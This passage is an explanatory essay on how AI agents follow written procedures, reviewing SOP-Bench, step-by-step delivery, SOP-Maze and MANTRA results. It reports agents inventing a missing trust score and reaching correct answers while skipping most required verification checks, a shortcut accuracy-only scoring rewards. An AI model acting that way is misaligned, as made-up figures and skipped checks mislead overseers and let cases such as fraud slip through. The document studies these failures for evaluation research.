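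The language model judged whether particular sequences of tiles were acceptable, and separate software combined its answers with evidence from the demonstrations. Without a description, the search ran out of rounds before finding a rule that explained the demonstrations as well as the true one did. With a description, many searches found exactly the right rule. Leaving the drying rule out of the description made little difference to the better of the two search methods, because the demonstrations supplied the missing information.

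Neither the description nor the demonstrations were reliable alone. Even when the description was complete, the software usually needed 5 to 15 rounds of comparison with the demonstrations. The results also improved when the language model could answer "unsure" instead of guessing. An incomplete script is therefore less dangerous if the software can detect the gaps and look for evidence elsewhere.

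The favourable result depends on who gave the demonstrations. The demonstrators followed the drying rule even though the written description left it out. An office gets the same benefit if its clerks know why the original-condition rule exists and are allowed to act on that knowledge. If they have to refuse every torn shirt, their demonstrations will have the same gap as the script.

A script can also make departures easier to spot. If fifty clerks handle refunds in fifty ways, nobody can easily tell whether one of them asked for a photo because the case was odd or because she always does. If they all follow the same steps, a request for a photo stands out. The office could then ask an experienced clerk to sort such departures into mistakes, habits and real exceptions. Choosing only typical records, as the Salesforce method does, would discard these departures.

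The search needn't cover every file either. If one in ten escalated cases is a real exception, a sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one. In an office without a script, it would take about 600 ordinary records to have the same chance. An expert could review the sampled cases without seeing the script's recommendation, then say what she would do if she were free to decide and which fact mattered. If the form has no place for that fact, the company can start recording it. She should also check a random sample of the other cases, since staff may not escalate every exception.

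The best time to collect demonstrations is before the script takes effect, while experienced staff still decide cases for themselves. An office that has missed that chance could let a few experienced staff decide a random sample of cases without the script. Decisions would be somewhat less consistent, and if one case in 200 is an exception, the office would need a sample of about 600 to be fairly sure of seeing one.

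## AI agents that follow written procedures

Software that learns from demonstrations needs records of people doing the work, but an AI agent, a language model that can operate other software, can start from a written procedure. A company can give it the same procedure it would give a new employee, without converting it into code. Researchers have tested this mainly on simulated office tasks. Most score the agent against the written procedure, so their tests detect skipped steps well but are poor at revealing steps missing from the procedure itself.

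### How an agent works through a procedure

Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *SOP-Bench*, developed one such test at Amazon. The agent receives a task, an SOP and a list of tools, which are small programs that each do one job. If the task is to register a new patient, for example, one tool might check the patient's insurance. The agent then repeats three steps:

1. The language model reads the SOP and everything that has happened so far, chooses a tool, and fills in the details the tool needs, such as the patient's name.
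2. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation.
3. The model reads the result and either chooses another tool or gives its final answer.

The tools return results the developers prepared in advance, so every agent faces the same cases. An agent's success rate is the share of tasks for which its final answer matches the stored answer. This rate equals the share of tasks it finishes multiplied by the share of finished tasks it gets right. An agent that finishes 81 of 90 tasks and gets 54 right scores 90% × 67% = 60%.

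The expanded version, *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026), has 2,411 tasks based on 13 procedures, including aircraft inspection and the classification of dangerous goods. Experts drafted each procedure. A language model then made the wording more consistent and generated the tools and test cases, and the experts checked its work.

This process can remove the kind of gap that real procedures contain. Nandi and colleagues cite a Texas clinic's SOP that tells staff to verify a patient's insurance at two points. It doesn't explain how to do this or why to do it twice, though staff presumably know. When the researchers' language model wrote a procedure without a description of the data, it produced an equally vague instruction to calculate a smoking risk "using preferred methodology". With the description, it listed the three possible answers: never, former and current. The researchers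 later put some ambiguity and irrelevant detail back into the procedures, but they still required every case to have an unambiguous answer.

An agent's score depends heavily on the material it receives. In the 2025 version, two kinds of agent using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 27% and 48% of tasks. In the expanded 2026 version, the figures with the same model were about 66% and 65%. Because the model was the same, the improvement must come from changes to the procedures, tools, test cases or agent software. The 2026 version also added some procedures, at least one of them easy, which would have raised the average.

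Irrelevant tools also hurt performance. On a procedure for labelling video, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 37% of tasks when it had only the six tools it needed, but 20.8% when it had 20 others as well. Agents may also make up missing information. In the 2025 tests, when a tool for calculating a user's trust score failed, an agent invented a number between 0 and 100 and continued.

### The same procedure, whole or in steps

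Developers usually put the whole standard operating procedure into the agent's instructions and let the model decide each next step. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) compares this with a stricter method, in which a separate program holds the procedure and releases one instruction at a time. The agent can't read ahead, because it receives the next instruction only after carrying out the current one and reporting what it did. Its general instructions also forbid it to improvise. The agent communicates with the program through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to tools.

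Schabert and Peters ran 15,475 trials on 13 SOP-Bench procedures. They used four models that anyone can download: the small, cheap Ministral 3 8B and the larger DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5. Each model attempted each task once with the whole procedure and once step by step, with the same content both times. They didn't test proprietary models such as Claude or GPT. Schabert works for Amazon Web Services, which sells access to the four models.

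### Filling in the details first

Both methods used procedures that Schabert and Peters had rewritten. In a preliminary study of 12 procedures, in which DeepSeek's instructions contained the whole procedure, the rewriting raised its average success rate from 61% to 83%.

The rewritten text specified the exact tool for each step, the details it needed, the thresholds for decisions, and what to do in edge cases. For example, "calculate the safety data sheet score" became an instruction that the agent "MUST call" a particular tool. The capitals follow a convention from internet standards, in which "MUST" marks a requirement and "SHOULD" a recommendation. The useful additions were facts about how to do the work. Adding only "MUST" and "SHOULD" made almost no difference in early experiments, and appending information about the tools to the original procedures raised the success rate by less than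 one point.

Like the fuller instructions at Bridgewater, the 22-point gain supports writing more down before automating, but only for details that someone already knew to add. The clearer text also made it easier for DeepSeek to work out an answer without using the expected tools. The share of correct answers that came from runs skipping most of those tools rose from 0.3% to 5.1%. The gain falls to about 18 points if only answers from runs that followed the procedure are counted.

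### Adherence and accuracy

Schabert and Peters measured adherence, or how often an agent followed the procedure, separately from accuracy. They counted a run as following the procedure if

(expected tools the agent used) ÷ (expected tools) ≥ 0.5

The researchers then calculated the share of all runs that both followed the procedure and ended in the right answer. They call this grounded accuracy, and it is labelled process-backed accuracy in the table. Raw accuracy counts every right answer, however the agent reached it. The figures cover 12 procedures and exclude video labelling, because the researchers thought the measure of adherence was unreliable for that task.

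| Model | Adherence, whole → steps | Process-backed accuracy, whole → steps | Change in raw accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 points |

The process-backed accuracy of Ministral, the small model, rose by 6.5 points, but about two-thirds of that gain came from right answers that followed the procedure replacing right answers reached by a shortcut. Its raw accuracy rose by only 2.3 points, which could be due to chance. Ministral evidently had trouble keeping track of a long procedure, and receiving it in steps helped. The larger models could already keep track of it, so receiving it in steps lost them some right answers and improved their accuracy little.

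Giving an agent a procedure one step at a time can make it more predictable. On the dangerous-goods procedure, GLM used its tools in six different orders when it had the whole text, but always in the same order when it received one step at a time. Not every model became more predictable. Ministral followed the procedure more often when it received one step at a time, but the number of different orders it used rose by almost half.

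The adherence figures need some caution because the test is lenient. If a procedure requires eight checks, an agent that makes four of them passes, even if it makes them in the wrong order or ignores the results. An adherence rate of 99% therefore doesn't mean the agent did 99% of the checks. Under a stricter test that required every expected tool, Schabert and Peters found that step-by-step delivery lowered adherence from 87% to 84% for GLM and from 89% to 83% for Kimi. They point out that SOP-Bench doesn't list the tools each task needs, so nobody can settle which measure is right.

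### Correct answers that skipped the checks

The most striking result came from "Know Your Business", a procedure for verifying a company before dealing with it. Each model attempted 90 cases with each method. A procedure counted as skipped if the agent used fewer than half the expected tools.

| Model | Correct with the whole procedure | Of these, skipped the procedure | Correct with steps | Of these, skipped the procedure |
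|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 50 | 22 | 39 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 73 | 36 | 35 | 0 |
| GLM | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Kimi | 71 | 34 | 54 | 0 |

When the models had the whole procedure, 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that skipped most of the verification, and a manager who checked only the answers would not detect this.

An agent can give the right answer for a poor reason. Suppose most companies that submit complete paperwork are legitimate. An agent that approves every complete application will usually be right without looking anything up, but it will also approve the rare fraudster with complete paperwork, the case the verification steps are meant to catch.

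The step-by-step results aren't reassuring either. DeepSeek did the checks but got most cases wrong, and its correct answers fell from 73 to 35. It may have misread what the tools returned, or the fault could lie in the procedure, the tools or the stored answers, as it did for a SOP-Bench procedure that Schabert and Peters dropped from their main comparison.

That procedure is for inspecting packages in a warehouse. It requires the agent to check a barcode with a tool and act on the result. A programming error made the tool report a match or a mismatch according to whether the order number was odd or even. The result contradicted the stored data in 62 of 150 cases, so an agent that always trusted the tool could get at most 88 right, or 58.7%. DeepSeek scored 45% with steps. It scored 57% with the whole procedure because it ignored the tool and read the barcode result directly from the task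 data.

Schabert and Peters treat the higher score as a warning that scoring by accuracy can reward shortcuts. That is fair, since nothing suggests that DeepSeek had noticed the fault. But an experienced warehouse worker who saw the scanner contradict the paperwork would also stop trusting the scanner. A rule that forces every agent to rely on the tool would prevent careless shortcuts, but it would also prevent agents from overriding the tool when they have good reason to.

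### Where agents needed to read ahead

Step-by-step delivery helped most where agents had been abandoning the procedure. On a procedure for detecting faked web traffic, process-backed accuracy rose by an average of 39.8 points across the four models. It fell on two procedures with many branches, by 21.6 points on one for classifying videos and by 14.0 points on the harder of two that dealt with referral bonus abuse.

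Schabert and Peters think agents lost accuracy on these procedures because they couldn't look ahead. In an invented example, step 4 of a referral procedure says to suspend two accounts that share a payment card, and step 7 makes an exception for members of one household. An agent with the whole text can read step 7 before it suspends anyone, but an agent that sees one step at a time may suspend a married couple before it reaches the exception. Procedures often give the general rule first and its exceptions later, so showing an agent one step at a time can hide even written exceptions.

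The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. For video classification and customer service, the researchers also worked out the expected tools from successful runs with the whole procedure, so a different but valid route could look like a failure. Without those two procedures, the average effect on process-backed accuracy was positive for all four models, although for GLM and Kimi it was less than a point and could be due to chance.

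A company could reduce the problem by writing each exception into the step it changes. Schabert and Peters suggest a more flexible program that chooses the next step based on the results so far, but they haven't tested one.

### Repairing a decision tree from step records

The agent reports on each step, including what it did, which tools it used and what it concluded, so its developers can see where a run went wrong. The agents tested with the whole procedure gave only a final answer, so finding a fault meant reading entire conversations.

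In trial runs of a customer-service procedure, agents scored 14 points lower when given steps than when given the whole text. According to the records, the failures came from steps 9 and 10, where the agent had to decide whether a problem was resolved or needed escalation. The conditions for escalation came first, so the agent escalated any case that met both sets of conditions without considering whether the problem was resolved.

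Suppose an agent's first rule is to escalate any loss of service, and its second is to close the case if a reset has restored the connection. The first rule still applies to a customer whose connection is working again, so the agent sends a solved problem to a specialist. Swapping the two rules fixes this.

Another AI agent read the records of the failed runs and made that kind of swap in under a minute. The gap fell from 14 points to 4, and the researchers traced the remaining 4 to a separate fault in step 9. Digital's staff similarly used the factory's problem reports to repair XCON, but they had to find the faulty rule themselves.

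The repair was possible because the benchmark contained the right answers, so the second agent knew which runs had failed and only had to find out why. An office has no list of right answers, so it can repair only the mistakes that a customer, employee or auditor has noticed. If an agent wrongly refused a torn shirt, for example, every step in the record would look correct.

Schabert and Peters also made their corrections using the same tasks on which they later tested the agents, so the procedures may suit those tasks unusually well. They reran every affected task after the corrections, so no result mixes old and new procedures. The whole-procedure agents had no equivalent round of corrections based on their own records.

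### A faulty procedure, followed consistently

Schabert and Peters acknowledge that step-by-step delivery makes the results of a good procedure more reliable, but also makes a poor procedure produce the same wrong result repeatedly. An agent that sometimes strays from a bad rule will get an occasional case right by accident.

It is also unclear which part of the method made the difference. The agents given one step at a time had shorter instructions, couldn't read ahead, and got extra advice at each step. The researchers suggest testing an agent that sees one step at a time but can ask to see any other. If that agent did as well, a company could get the benefit of short instructions without hiding the exceptions from the agent.

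Some of the extra advice, such as treating an empty result from a tool as a success, could be dangerous outside a test. That rule may suit tools that return prepared answers, but in a real office an empty result could mean that a fraud check never ran. Robodebt's software made a similar mistake when it treated a missing reply as grounds for a debt. Real tools also time out and change without notice, which the experiment did not include.

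The method also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much per task, because the model had to process the growing conversation again at every step. Storing the repeated text would reduce the cost. Even so, Ministral with steps cost about one cent per task, half as much as Kimi with the whole procedure. A company might reasonably accept the small model's lower accuracy for routine work if people checked the results, but not where a mistake would do serious harm.

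### Real conversations and long manuals

SOP-Bench's tasks arrive as tidy data, but customers change their minds and talk over background noise. For *SOP-Maze*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) grouped 300,000 records of requests that departments at Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services company, had sent to language models. They built 397 tasks from the 23 most common kinds of request. The paper's 2026 version divides those tasks into 3,422 subtasks.

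Some of the procedures are wide, with dozens of possible outcomes after only a few choices. Others are deep, with long chains of steps. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.2, and anything else earns nothing. Claude Opus 4 got 131 tasks right and gave wrong but properly formatted answers to another 227, so it scored

(131 + 0.2 × 227) ÷ 397 = 0.44

Only 33% of its answers were right, and the best model in the 2025 test did barely better. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents, but the kinds of mistake are still informative.

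Models often took a wrong branch or skipped a step because they wrongly treated its conditions as already met. They also tended to apply a general rule when the procedure gave priority to a more specific one. XCON, by contrast, automatically used the more specific rule.

Models also misunderstood some of the conversations. One customer threatened to complain and then said, "I'll let it slide this time," but models still recorded a complaint. Another customer answered the phone while driving, and models mistook her "yes" for part of the directions from her navigation system. Few SOPs would explain either case, because any employee would understand what the customer meant. Call centres could leave this ubiquitous expertise out of their scripts.

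Wang and colleagues simplified some tasks to find out what caused the errors. One task involved measuring how long an agent took to reply to a customer. Claude Opus 4 was right 40% of the time with the full procedure, but all three models tested reached 90% when asked the question directly. On a task that depended on recognising sarcasm, the same models levelled off at around 70% however much the researchers simplified it. Shorter instructions can therefore fix some failures, but not those caused by a model's lack of understanding of people.

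In *MANTRA*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to test whether an agent obeyed a manual of 50 pages or more without having people write every test by hand. Suppose an employee asks for a monitor, and the company's purchasing manual says to use existing stock first. If the monitor is in stock, the agent must check the inventory and then assign someone to collect it, without creating a purchase order. Software can verify each of these requirements from the agent's list of actions.

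In MANTRA, the language model GPT-5.4 writes such checks from the manual and separately writes a formal description of which actions the manual allows in which circumstances. A solver program then searches for sequences of up to 16 actions that satisfy the checks but break the formal description, or the reverse. If it finds one, the checks, the description or both are probably wrong, and the language model tries to correct the error.

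The final benchmark contains 285 of the 703 test cases that MANTRA generated. Anand and colleagues ran six models on these 285 cases, five times each, and none complied with the manuals at a very high rate. In 76% of the failed checks, the agent had left out a required action or one that had to come before or after another. This agrees with Schabert and Peters' finding that agents skip steps when they work from a whole procedure.

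Anand and colleagues didn't review the conflicts that the software left unresolved. Many probably came from errors in the generated checks, but some may come from ambiguous sentences in the manual. A company could ask experienced staff about those sentences before automating anything. The solver can't detect rules missing from the manual, though, because both versions come from the same text.

### Cases where the procedure is silent or wrong

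All three benchmarks largely treat the written procedure as the standard of correctness. SOP-Bench's experts check that the test data "accurately reflects SOP logic". MANTRA checks whether the agent did what the manual requires. In SOP-Maze tasks that call for a free reply, the model must pick a numbered response from the procedure, so a better reply that isn't in the procedure can't get full marks.

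When a procedure contradicted itself, Wang and colleagues asked the people who used it what they wanted, and they kept a task only if at least three annotators agreed on a single answer. This brought some unwritten knowledge into the benchmark, but the agents never had to deal with those contradictions, as an agent in a real office would.

Scoring agents against the procedure can rank the worse agent higher. Suppose a refund office's procedure gives the wrong answer in 50 of 1,000 cases. Agent A always follows it. Agent B follows it in the 950 cases where it is right and departs from it to give the right answer in 40 of the other 50. Agent A scores higher for following the procedure, although it gets 950 cases right and Agent B gets 990.

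| | Score against the procedure | Score against an expert's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 100% | 95% |
| Agent B | 96% | 99% |

A company that chose by the first column would reject the better agent. It would also have no reason to suspect that its SOP was wrong, because Agent A's score would be perfect.

The torn-shirt experiment avoided this problem by comparing language models' decisions with people's instead of with the store's policy. The *Era by Eon* benchmark tested a different kind of gap, in which nobody had told the agents which company records to rely on. Both tests are small, but they come closer to measuring how an agent handles exceptions than a much larger test of obedience does.

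*The steps nobody thought to write down* (Friesen, 2026) reports that agent trials at Teknion, an office-furniture maker, keep revealing work that nobody had documented. John Comacchio, who runs the company's technology, has long relied on watching how people work, which is what Forsythe recommended to the builders of expert systems. One company's experience is weak evidence of how often this happens, but a trial is an easy way to look for missing steps if experienced staff review the results before they affect customers.

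To build a better benchmark, researchers could ask such staff for cases in which they would depart from the SOP, mix these with ordinary cases, and record what the agent does with each. They would have to count unnecessary escalations as well as missed exceptions, since an agent that passed every case to a person would never miss an exception. Giving the agent the SOP one step at a time could make the test easier to run if the agent could reply at any step that the instruction didn't fit the case. Schabert and Peters didn't test that option, and they instructed their agents not to improvise, which discouraged such replies.
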